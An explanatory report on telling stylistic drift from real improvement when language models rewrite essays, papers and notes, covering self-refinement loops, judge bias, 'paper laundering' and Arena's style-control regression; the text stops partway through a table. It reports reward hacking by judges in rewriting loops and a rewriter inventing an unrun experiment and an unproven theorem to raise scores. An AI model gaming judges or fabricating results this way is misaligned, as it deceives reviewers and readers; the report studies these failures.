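# Telling Stylistic Drift from Real Improvement in Rewritten Text

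## What is the difference between a preferred revision and a better one?

People use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to rewrite student essays, scientific abstracts, clinical notes and computer code. To find out whether the rewriting helped, they usually have a person or a second model read both versions and either score each one or pick the better one. A higher score alone doesn't show whether the text improved or only moved towards a style the judge likes, with the same arguments and mistakes as before.

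### The rewriting loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in its simplest form. A model writes a draft, and the same model then comments on it under a prompt that asks for comments specific enough to act on. The model uses the draft and comments to write a revision. The cycle repeats until the comments contain a stop signal or the loop reaches a fixed limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments.

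In other versions, a different model or a person does the scoring and commenting. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) adds a judging step to every round, which discards revisions that don't improve on the last version. Without that step the answers grew wordier, and in one illustration the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. The judging step therefore helps, but if the judge favors a feature that doesn't make answers better, the loop will select for that feature in every round.

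In this report, the *original* is the text before rewriting and the *revision* is the text after it. The *judge* scores or compares texts, and can be a language model (a *model judge*) or a person (a *human judge*). *Substance* is what a text says and how well it does its task, which covers its claims, evidence, reasoning, correctness and completeness. *Style* is how a text presents that substance, including its length, formatting, wording, tone and expressed confidence. *Stylistic drift* happens when rewritten texts move towards features the judge rewards without improving in substance, whether or not anyone intends it.

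The results in *Self-Refine* give one reason to distinguish preferred revisions from better ones. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its original ones by 74.6 to 25.4. On maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong, the same loop raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 had plenty and stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was that everything looked good. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, found something similar with newer models. Most models' scores changed by only −1.2 to +2.5 points when they refined their own answers to science and maths questions.

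The loop sometimes improves more than style. One task in *Self-Refine* asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, which a program can count, and GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. The dialogue result is harder to interpret, because a three-to-one preference could mean that the replies became more helpful, chattier, or both.

Suppose a language model rewrites 200 student essays. A judge scores every original and every revision out of 10, and the mean rises from 6.0 to 7.0. When the judge sees each pair side by side, it prefers the revision in 70% of pairs (140 essays). The revisions are on average 30% longer. These figures don't show whether the essays got better, since the added text could be evidence or padding.

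### Old content, new style

To take the one-point rise apart, someone has to create two texts that the loop never produced. Each essay exists as old content in old style (the original) and as new content in new style (the revision). The missing combinations are the original's content in the revision's style, and the revision's content in the original's style. Suppose a careful paraphraser supplies both and the judge scores all four versions. In the invented example the means are:

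| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Old content** | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| **New content** | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Changing only the style raises the score by 0.7 (6.0 to 6.7), and changing only the content raises it by 0.3 (6.0 to 6.3). These gains add up to the full point, and each is the same size whether or not the other change is made. On these numbers, most of the apparent improvement is the judge's response to style.

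Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give an exact definition of the quantity at work here. Their subject is reward models, which are models that developers train to score text in place of a person. Write R(x, y) for the score of a response y to a prompt x. The effect of an attribute, say a formal tone, is then

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

the average difference in score between a response with the attribute and the same response without it, everything else being identical. That last condition is the hard part. Sorting a pile of essays into long and short and comparing the averages will not meet it, because the long essays may also be the better-argued ones.

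Researchers who study the teaching of writing ran comparisons of this kind on human judges long before they could test language models. *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions* (Mendelsohn and Cumming, 1987) reported how 26 university teachers ranked eight compositions by students writing in a second language. The compositions had roughly equal content but combined good or bad language with good or bad organisation. One had good organisation and poor language. Instructors of English as a second language gave it a mean rank of 3.3 (1 being best) and literature professors gave it 4.1, but engineering professors gave it 6.9, which put it among the essays that were weak in both respects. The gap remained when the teachers ranked it again six months later. So a figure like 0.7 depends on the judge as much as on the essays, and another judge could produce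 a different table from the same texts.

The table above is also suspiciously neat, in that style is worth the same whatever the content. Change one cell. Let new content in old style score 6.0 instead of 6.3, perhaps because the new arguments are there but the prose is so tangled that the judge gives no credit for them. Now the answer depends on the order of the subtraction:

- Change the style first, and style earns 0.7 (6.0 to 6.7) and content 0.3 (6.7 to 7.0).
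- Change the content first, and content earns nothing (6.0 to 6.0) and style earns the whole point (6.0 to 7.0).

Economists know this problem from attempts to split wage gaps into causes. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the order stops mattering only if every interaction between the factors is zero. His remedy is to report the interaction as an item of its own. With f for the mean score, the first subscript for style and the second for content (0 for old, 1 for new), the split is

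f₁₁ − f₀₀ = (f₁₀ − f₀₀) + (f₀₁ − f₀₀) + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀).

For the altered table, that gives 1.0 = 0.7 + 0 + 0.3. The final 0.3 belongs to neither style nor content, because it appears only when both change. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither works without the other, so no share of the cure can be credited to the drug alone.

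Interactions like this do occur when people mark essays. In a 1979 experiment that Mendelsohn and Cumming used as their model, Freedman rewrote student essays to be stronger or weaker in content, organisation, sentence structure and mechanics. Content and organisation had the largest effect on the twelve raters' scores, but the effects of sentence structure and mechanics depended on how well organised the essay was.

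Sometimes the right order depends on the practical question. The effect of style on old content, 0.7 in the altered table, is the one to use when asking whether restyling the originals would have earned the same marks. The effect of style on new content, 1.0, applies when asking how much the revisions would lose if they were put back into the original style. Reber and colleagues similarly distinguish between adding an attribute to texts that lack it and removing it from texts that have it, and they report that the two effects can differ substantially.

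### Is style part of quality?

So far the 0.7 has looked like something to subtract. That is not obviously right. *Self-Refine* opens with a person who drafts an email reading "Send me the data ASAP" and then softens it into a polite request. The request is the same and the style is different, and the polite version is a better email, because not annoying a colleague was part of the job. (The polite version also asks for the data at the colleague's "earliest convenience", which is not the same deadline. Even in a one-line email, style and substance do not come apart cleanly.)

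There is decent evidence that clearer wording helps readers. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers used a self-refinement method to build a system that simplifies difficult texts while losing as little content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified versions of 31 texts, in fields from law to biomedicine. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and found the reading easier. The gain is modest, but it is a gain in comprehension, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

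Rewording a proof cannot make it correct if its fourth line is false, though it may help a reader spot the mistake. A judge who marks proofs for correctness is wrong to give an extra half point to the one with smoother wording.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times, with instructions to keep every claim, method, result and number. For ten of the abstracts, a model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original with the first and tenth versions, and it chose the tenth every time. Its scores for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 5.0 out of 5 and its scores for clarity from 4.0 to 5.0, while technical fidelity stayed at 5.0. The same judge gave all these scores, so the perfect fidelity score may not be reliable. If it is accurate, the judge preferred the tenth version almost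 entirely for its style. The tenth version may well be better for a reader with a minute to decide whether to open the paper, even though the research it describes has not improved.

There are two camps on what to do about this. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) separate a research idea's substance from its presentation and hold that a sound judge should give the same mark to every presentation of the same substance. They have a good reason, since the marks decide which ideas get money and laboratory time, and confident prose should not earn an idea either. But one of the five dimensions their judges mark is clarity, which is the most sensitive to style on their index (1.185, against 0.702 for feasibility). Surely a change in wording should affect the clarity mark, but not the feasibility mark.

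The other camp holds that style is part of what people want from an answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang discuss a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They imagine one model that is terse and correct and another that is less accurate but gives long, well-formatted replies, and they decline to name a winner because the answer is "not one dimensional". They also concede that length can come with quality, as when a reasoning problem gets a worked explanation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which covers a similar French site, notes that statistically removing the effect of style may remove either a bias or a useful signal of quality, and that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can settle which. Such an experiment would show whether presentation sways the votes, but whether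 it *should* sway them depends on what the text is for.

Adding substance does not always make a text better either. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) reports on a loop that refined clinical notes. A model judge's completeness score rose in 176 of 183 cases, by 17.3 points on average, but word overlap with the reference notes for the same consultations fell in 165. The scoring guide rewarded listing every fact in the transcript, while the reference notes were selective. Which note is better depends on the reader, since a lawyer reconstructing the visit might want everything, while a doctor with ten minutes before the next patient probably would not.

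Evaluators therefore have to decide what the texts are for before scoring them. Substance includes how well a text does its task, so the task determines which features count as substance. If the 200 invented essays are entries for a prize in economic reasoning, the 0.7 should be subtracted. If they are meant to explain economics to newspaper readers, some of it may be improvement the rewriting was meant to produce. Evaluators who wait until they have the scores can too easily choose a purpose that suits whatever the model did well.

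### Three questions for a check

With the purpose fixed, a check can go after three different things.

*Does the judge react to style?* The test is to change the presentation, keep the content the same and see whether the score changes. The 0.7 measures this reaction. A small reaction doesn't show that a judge is reliable, though. Ji and colleagues tested OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, and in one setting it scarcely responded to style (0.078 on the index). In that setting it also scored the stronger of two ideas higher in almost none of the test pairs, because it gave nearly everything the same score.

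The 0.3 reflects only the judge's opinion of the new content, so it doesn't establish that the content improved. A judge can score an invented statistic as highly as a real one. Checking the claims themselves gives better evidence, as a solve rate does for maths.

None of the four cells shows whether the reader benefited. Finding out requires measuring what actual readers understood or could do afterwards. A revision can benefit readers without adding any content, as the simplified texts did. If the extra 30% of length in the invented essays is all sound argument but readers give up halfway through, the revision has failed them, and the judge's 7.0 will not reflect that.

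## Do judges' scores rise when a rewrite has not improved?

A judge's scores can rise through several rounds of rewriting while human readers see no improvement. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with student essays and two models that are now several generations old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some later experiments with newer models left out the human markers, so this older one is still worth knowing in detail.

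### A judge inside the loop

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. Researchers usually see it in training, when a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings to earn a higher reward. Pan and colleagues asked whether it could also happen within a single conversation, where those settings stay fixed and the model only reads comments and tries again.

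Pan and colleagues took 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications and ran a loop much like the one in *Self-Refine*, with one copy of a model as author and another as judge. The judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, gave an overall mark and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced a chain of six versions, counting the original. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each copy received one previous round of the exchange or three. Running the 23 essays under all four combinations produced 92 chains for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4.

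The human judges were 23 freelancers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities, and they used the same marking guide. Three judges marked each version. No judge marked two versions from the same chain, so none could reward a text for following earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the human judges and the model judge gave the original essays similar marks. The model judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The judges agreed only on grammar and punctuation, for which both kept giving higher marks. For depth, detail and style, the human marks stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in later ones. The first rewrite may well have improved these essays, but the later ones mostly raised the model judge's marks.

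GPT-4 did better. Its judge still gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human raters' scores also rose for the later versions, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

Pan and colleagues print one GPT-3.5 chain at length, about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. The model judge gave the first four versions these marks:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
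|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style** | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **Depth** | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| **Detail** | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| **Originality** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **Conventions** | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first rewrite replaced the student's "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered". The mark for detail rose from 5 to 8, though a reader could reasonably prefer the student's wording. The judge then asked for deeper reflection. The second rewrite added a few stronger adjectives and two closing sentences on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite repeats the second word for word, yet the judge took off one point for depth and two for detail. A mark from this judge could evidently move by two points with no change in the text, so only averages over many essays mean much.

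### What a shared history does

Pan and colleagues also collected scores from an "offline judge", the same model with the same guide, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that GPT-3.5 favours its own prose, because the offline judge was also GPT-3.5 and did not favour it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge, being the same model, make the same mistakes in interpreting the marking guide and so drift together towards texts that both overrate. That can't fully explain the result either, because the offline judge should have made the same mistakes. Something in the conversation must also contribute, possibly that the judge in the loop can see its own advice and that the author has followed it.

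The experiment with different amounts of history supports the same conclusion. When the author and the judge saw the same number of previous rounds, the model's scores differed from the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text cannot explain this, since the matched one-round setting produced a gap with less text than the mismatched settings. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a history matters more than its length.

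The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the inflation itself. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a real gap could fail to reach significance. It is also unclear why showing the judge two extra rounds should make it more accurate, and Pan and colleagues call some of their own trends counterintuitive.

Still, using a fresh judge takes little effort. Suppose a judge gives 200 essays a mean score of 6.0 before rewriting, takes part in the rewriting conversation, and then gives the rewrites a mean of 7.0. A fresh copy of the judge gives the originals 6.0 and the rewrites 6.4. Then 0.6 of the one-point rise appears only when the judge has taken part in the conversation, and the other 0.4 still has to be explained.

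### Fresh judges and rewritten papers

The remaining 0.4 could still be inflation. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) drew 60 papers at random from the submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A model judge reviewed each paper. A language model then rewrote the paper once using that review, and model judges scored the new version with no record of the rewriting. The experiment covered all 24 combinations of two rewriting models, three judges and four wordings of the instruction. The mean score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale across these conditions, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Baumann and colleagues call the practice *paper laundering* and estimate that it costs about 25 cents a paper.

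GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT judges tended to reward it more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which fits the known tendency of models to favour their own output. But Claude also raised more scores than it lowered, so using a judge from another developer seems to reduce the effect but not remove it.

This appears to contradict the 2024 result, in which the offline judge stayed close to the human markers. But the studies differ in two ways besides the age of the models. First, although Baumann and colleagues' judge had no memory of the rewriting, the rewriter had read its complaints and could act on them. For example, a rewriter told that a paper lacks a discussion of limitations can add one. Second, Pan and colleagues compared the model's marks with human marks for the same essays, whereas Baumann and colleagues measured only how far the model's scores rose, which does not show whether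 the scores were inflated or the papers improved by as much.

### Did the papers get better?

Baumann and colleagues say no, and argue partly from word counts. On average, the rewriter removed 29 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and added 52. It removed 23 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and added 34. The paper reports increases of 78% and 45%, but these percentages compare the words added with the words removed, not with the whole text. The net increase is about 23 hedges and 10 emphatic words in a full-length conference paper. Some of the added hedges may also be honest qualifications that improve the paper, and a word count can't separate these from padding. For example, if a method worked on two datasets, "suggests" is more accurate than "shows".

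Baumann and colleagues got better evidence by reading the papers. They picked five at random from those whose score had risen by at least a point and compared them with the originals. Most of the changes were to presentation, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one rewrite contained an experiment that nobody had run, complete with accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem for which the original offered no proof. So in at least one case, the score rose even though invented results had made the substance worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges that score an answer with no reference to check it against. Their false positive rate fell from 72% to 1% once they had to commit to their own answer first.

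Five papers are too few to show how often this happened among the 60, especially since Baumann and colleagues chose them from those with the biggest gains. They also admit that some edits were substantive and that one of these, a section on societal impact in a paper about making undetectable deepfakes, seemed sensible.

Baumann and colleagues report no human scores for the rewritten papers. They had GPT-5.1 review their own manuscript and printed the review in an appendix. It correctly lists as a weakness that no blinded experts rated the two versions. If reviewers who did not know which version they had been given also scored the rewrites about 0.45 higher, the word "laundering" would be hard to defend. Such a test would need many reviewers, since human reviewers' scores for the sampled papers correlated at only 0.14.

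It would also help to test a neutral rewrite, in which a model corrects the language of each paper without seeing the review. If this alone raised scores by 0.4 points, nearly all of the gain would come from polish. If it didn't raise them at all, the gain would come from answering the review, and someone would have to check whether the complaints were fair and the answers true.

Baumann and colleagues address the objection that rewriting improves papers. They agree that AI can help authors with readability and grammar, but reply that in laundering no person checks the result. They also argue that the changes are purely textual, with no new experiments behind them, and serve the judge's preferences rather than the science. They add that authors are responsible for everything printed under their names, including invented passages, and that even if the papers became clearer, they would also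 become more alike.

These are good reasons for a conference not to let model judges decide what it accepts, but they are weaker as an answer to the objection. A change that raises a judge's score may also please a reader, and the dispute is about whether it does. Baumann and colleagues' best answer is the invented experiment, in which a judge gives a higher score for something no careful reader would want.

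### Rewritten texts grow alike

To measure whether rewriting made papers more alike, Baumann and colleagues turned each paper's abstract and introduction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the content and language of a text, and compared the papers pair by pair. The mean similarity was 0.497 for the originals and 0.529 for the rewritten versions, a rise of 6.5%. They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers make only 1,770, and 6,903 is the number that 118 texts would make. Some papers may have entered the comparison more than once, which would matter if two rewrites of the same paper counted as a pair.

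Even a reliable measure of convergence would not show whether the papers had improved. Students who all learn to state their thesis early will write more similar essays, and probably better ones. Convergence is worrying when the texts move towards something that only the judge values.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that judges' scores can rise without any improvement in the text. It compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with machine-written papers on the same topics. The main judge, the model DeepSeek-R1, gave the machine-written papers a mean of 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. The machine-written papers had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, though part of the difference in vocabulary may arise because they were shorter (about 4,600 words against 5,500) and so had less room to repeat words. Their higher scores despite their shorter length go against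 the usual finding that model judges give longer texts higher scores. A model then polished the human papers paragraph by paragraph, supposedly without changing the content. Most measures of their style moved towards those of the machine-written papers, and their mean score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once 40% of the text had been polished.

In the 15 pairs where the model judge had most favoured the machine-written paper, human readers who did not know the origin of either paper chose the human-written one 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%. Disagreement was most likely in those pairs, so the figures exaggerate the difference over the whole collection. But they do show that the model could give a higher mark to a paper that people thought was worse. This also matters for the invented essays, which grew by 30%. Correcting their scores for length is an obvious precaution, but it would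 not remove the effect of vocabulary if the judge was responding to that.

### Low scores tend to rise anyway

In another *LLM-REVal* experiment, Li and colleagues had a model use the model judge's reviews to revise papers that had scored below the acceptance threshold of 6. The mean score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers. The model that wrote the machine-written papers had predicted their results instead of running experiments, and the revision did not improve that evidence.

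Some of this rise would probably have happened without any revision, because every judge's marks contain some luck. A paper that deserves a 6.0 will sometimes get a 5.6, and papers chosen for their low marks are more likely to have been marked too low. Their marks will tend to rise at a second reading even if nobody has changed a word. Baumann and colleagues avoided this effect, called *regression to the mean*, by choosing their papers at random.

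Li and colleagues also had three other models score the 22 machine-written papers before and after revision:

| Judge | Original | Revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| **Qwen3** | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| **GPT-4o** | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Only DeepSeek-R1's scores decided which papers to revise, so this kind of luck can't have raised the other three judges' gains. Those gains average about 0.10, a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The other two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's gain may have been luck, but the revisions also answered its own complaints and so may have suited it better than the other judges. Having DeepSeek-R1 score the unrevised papers a second time would separate the two explanations.

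Li and colleagues believe that the papers improved, and they have some human evidence. Two co-authors took the problems raised in the first reviews, compared the matching paragraphs in both versions and judged whether the revision had dealt with each problem. They set aside 56 problems that no rewording could fix and counted 81 of the remaining 174 as improved, or 47%, although the paper's own tallies leave 194 problems, which would make it 42%. So some of the gain was probably real. But the co-authors had to know which paragraph was the revised one to make this judgment, nobody checked whether the revision had done damage elsewhere, and no human rescored the whole papers.

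### When people agreed that the revision was better

In other studies, human judges did prefer the texts a loop produced. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that revises scientific papers. It first uses a collection of 26,707 conference submissions to find a marking guide whose scores predict how often other researchers will cite a paper a year after it appears. One model then rewrites a paper, another scores it with that guide, and the system continues from the best-scoring version. As in the loop that went wrong with GPT-3.5, a model's scores steer the rewriting, yet human experts preferred the revision to the original 79% of the time. Because the system instructs the rewriting model to change only the presentation and leave the results alone, the 79% is evidence that the papers became more readable, not that the research improved.

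In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked 411 finance professionals to compare and critique model-written briefs about companies, which produced 3,853 critiques. A model revised the most popular briefs, using either the written critiques or only the votes. Another 100 professionals, who did not know which version was which, then judged the results. They rated both kinds of revision significantly better than the briefs the first group had ranked top. The critiques led to changes that drew more on knowledge of finance, while the votes were more useful for finding and cutting irrelevant material.

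Many rounds of editing don't necessarily harm a text either. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three native English speakers ranked edited versions of arguments by overall quality. They ranked a version labelled "11th", apparently the result of eleven rounds of editing, first 82% of the time, and the version labelled "1st" first only 9% of the time. By contrast, GPT-3.5's essays improved only in grammar after the first round. The way a model edits may partly explain the difference. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) tracked readers' preferences as edits accumulated and found the steadiest improvement with GPT-4o, which added little text and stayed close to the original meaning.

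The successful rewrites may have benefited from information from outside the model. The marking guide in *APRES* came from citation counts and the advice on the briefs came from people who work in finance, whereas GPT-3.5 had a general guide and its own reading of it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) offers some indirect support for this explanation. When people tried three tasks a second time, their answers improved on all of them, by 5% to 18%. No model improved consistently, and on a task built on film ratings every model's second answers were worse than its first, by 5% to 29%. But these tasks called for short answers, not rewritten prose, and the studies of prose differ in their models, texts and readers as well as in their feedback. A fair test would give one rewriter the same texts twice, once with its own comments and once with an expert's.

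Ling and colleagues also report that the gains were concentrated among the briefs that were weaker to begin with. The mean rise from 6.0 to 7.0 in the invented essays could likewise reflect a large improvement in the poor essays and none in the good ones. Dividing the 200 essays by their original marks would test this. The marks used to divide them should come from a different judge than the marks used to measure the gain, or regression to the mean will produce the same pattern by itself.

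## How does Chatbot Arena's style control work, and does it carry over to rewriting?

The judge in the invented example prefers the revision in 70% of pairs, but the revisions are on average 30% longer, so we can't tell how often it would prefer a revision of the same length as its original. The team behind the voting site Chatbot Arena has a similar problem, since some chatbots write longer and more heavily formatted answers than others. They use *style control*, which estimates people's preferences with a regression that includes the measured style differences between the two answers. Anyone with a file of comparisons can try it, because it needs only existing votes and features that a program can count. But rewriting tends to produce the kind of data that the method handles worst.

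### Turning votes into ratings

A vote shows only which of two answers won. To rank a hundred models, the site has to combine votes from many pairings, and a plain win rate would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Arena's *FAQ* says the site chose this method because it has a long record with paired comparisons, runs quickly and is easy to extend.

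Bradley–Terry gives each competitor a positive strength, α, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ).

Suppose three chatbots have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. The first should beat the second in 6 out of 8 votes (75%), and the second should beat the third in 2 out of 3 (67%). So the first should beat the third in 6 out of 7 (86%), even if voters have never compared those two. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses the same formula to place texts on a scale, for example by how negative an advertisement is.

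Statisticians usually rewrite the formula in *log-odds*. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Taking the logarithm turns a ratio of strengths into a difference. If β is the logarithm of α, then

ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = βᵢ − βⱼ.

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 0.85 means 70%, and 2.2 means 90%.

We can now find the strengths with logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per model. The model on the left gets a 1, the model on the right a −1 and every other model a 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the coefficients, one per model, that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between coefficients matter, so a leaderboard can use any zero point and scale. On the usual scale, a lead of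 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

### Adding style to the regression

Tianle Li and colleagues extended this regression in August 2024. Their post first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, on the blog of the research group that then ran the site. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects a model judge's verdicts for length, had already used a similar regression. Li and colleagues kept one coefficient per model and added one per style feature:

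ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from *markdown*, the typed symbols that a chat window displays as formatting.

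The length feature is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The division makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. Li and colleagues point out that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ greatly in length. The feature is 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. They then rescale every feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across votes, so that the coefficients for length and headers are comparable.

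The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. A chatbot might write 80 tokens on one question and 600 on the next, and the opposing answer is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer. If models win more often when their answer is the longer one, the length coefficient goes up. Setting every z to zero then gives the predicted result of a contest between two answers that match on all four features.

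The estimated coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would therefore win about 56% of the time. That may seem a small advantage, but many models on the leaderboard had similar ratings. These are some of the rank changes that LMSYS reported (several models can share a rank):

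| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| **Grok-2 mini** | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that length was the dominant style factor and markdown effects were secondary. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, also found that length mattered more than markdown. But controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places in the rankings, while controlling for length alone moved it up only two. A coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference in a feature, but a model's rank also depends on how far it differs from its rivals on that feature and how close their scores are.

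Long answers also tend to contain more formatting, so the coefficient for one feature partly reflects the effects of others. When Li and colleagues left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. *What Wins a Vote?* reports the same overlap in about 137,000 votes from the French site. When bold text was the only style feature in the regression, one standard deviation more of it raised an answer's odds of winning by 27%. That fell to 19% with other formatting included, and to 11% with length and language included too. In that last regression, length raised the odds by only 8%, while a more varied vocabulary, which Arena's four features don't cover, raised them by 17%. Length evidently doesn't dominate for every group of voters or every set of features.

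### Tone, waiting time and the current leaderboards

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and the answer's tone to the style controls. A language model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. After this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The new coefficients were small compared with the 0.238 for length: 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative one and almost zero for emojis.

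Oddly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed when it is polite. A single coefficient for rudeness averages the preferences of visitors who wanted it and those who did not.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, built from comparisons people make during ordinary chatbot conversations. Its regression controls for length, markdown and loading time. It uses the plain difference in tokens for length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3, which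 often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and style control has been the default on its main leaderboard since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboards, is free to download and includes a worked example of style-controlled ranking.

Arena has also changed how it uses style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in chat. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for a new kind of comparison that starts partway through a conversation. One is for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other is for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies came from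 a model by the same company. Anyone comparing originals with revisions could correct for screen position in the same way, as long as the revision isn't always on the same side.

### The 70% after adjustment

For the invented essays there are only two competitors, "original" and "revision". Both versions in a pair come from the same student and answer the same question, so the differences between one student and another largely cancel out. That leaves a short equation:

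ln [P(revision wins) / P(original wins)] = δ + γz.

Here z is the length feature, γ is the effect of length on this judge, and δ is the revision's advantage when the two versions are equally long.

A win rate of 70% is 0.85 in log-odds. If a revision is 30% longer than its original, the length feature is (1.3 − 1) / (1.3 + 1), or 0.13. Suppose γ is 4. Length then accounts for 4 × 0.13 = 0.52 of the 0.85 and leaves 0.33 for δ, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. On this assumption, the judge would have preferred 116 of the 200 revisions instead of 140 if they had been no longer than the originals.

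That correction is large, and it depends heavily on the length coefficient of 4. Arena's coefficient of 0.249 is not directly comparable with it, because Arena's applies to a rescaled feature. Suppose the standard deviation of the length feature among Arena's votes were 0.3 (another invented figure). Arena's coefficient would then equal 0.83 on the essays' scale, and length would account for only 0.11. The adjusted win rate would be 68%, compared with 58% from the same votes using a coefficient of 4.

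### When every revision is longer

The natural solution is to estimate the coefficient from the essays themselves, but that may be impossible. Suppose the rewriter lengthens every essay by exactly 30%. Then z is 0.13 in all 200 pairs, and the votes determine only the sum δ + 0.13γ, which must come to 0.85. Any of these combinations fits the data perfectly:

| Length coefficient (γ) | Due to length (0.13γ) | Due to other changes (δ) | Win rate at equal length |
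|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
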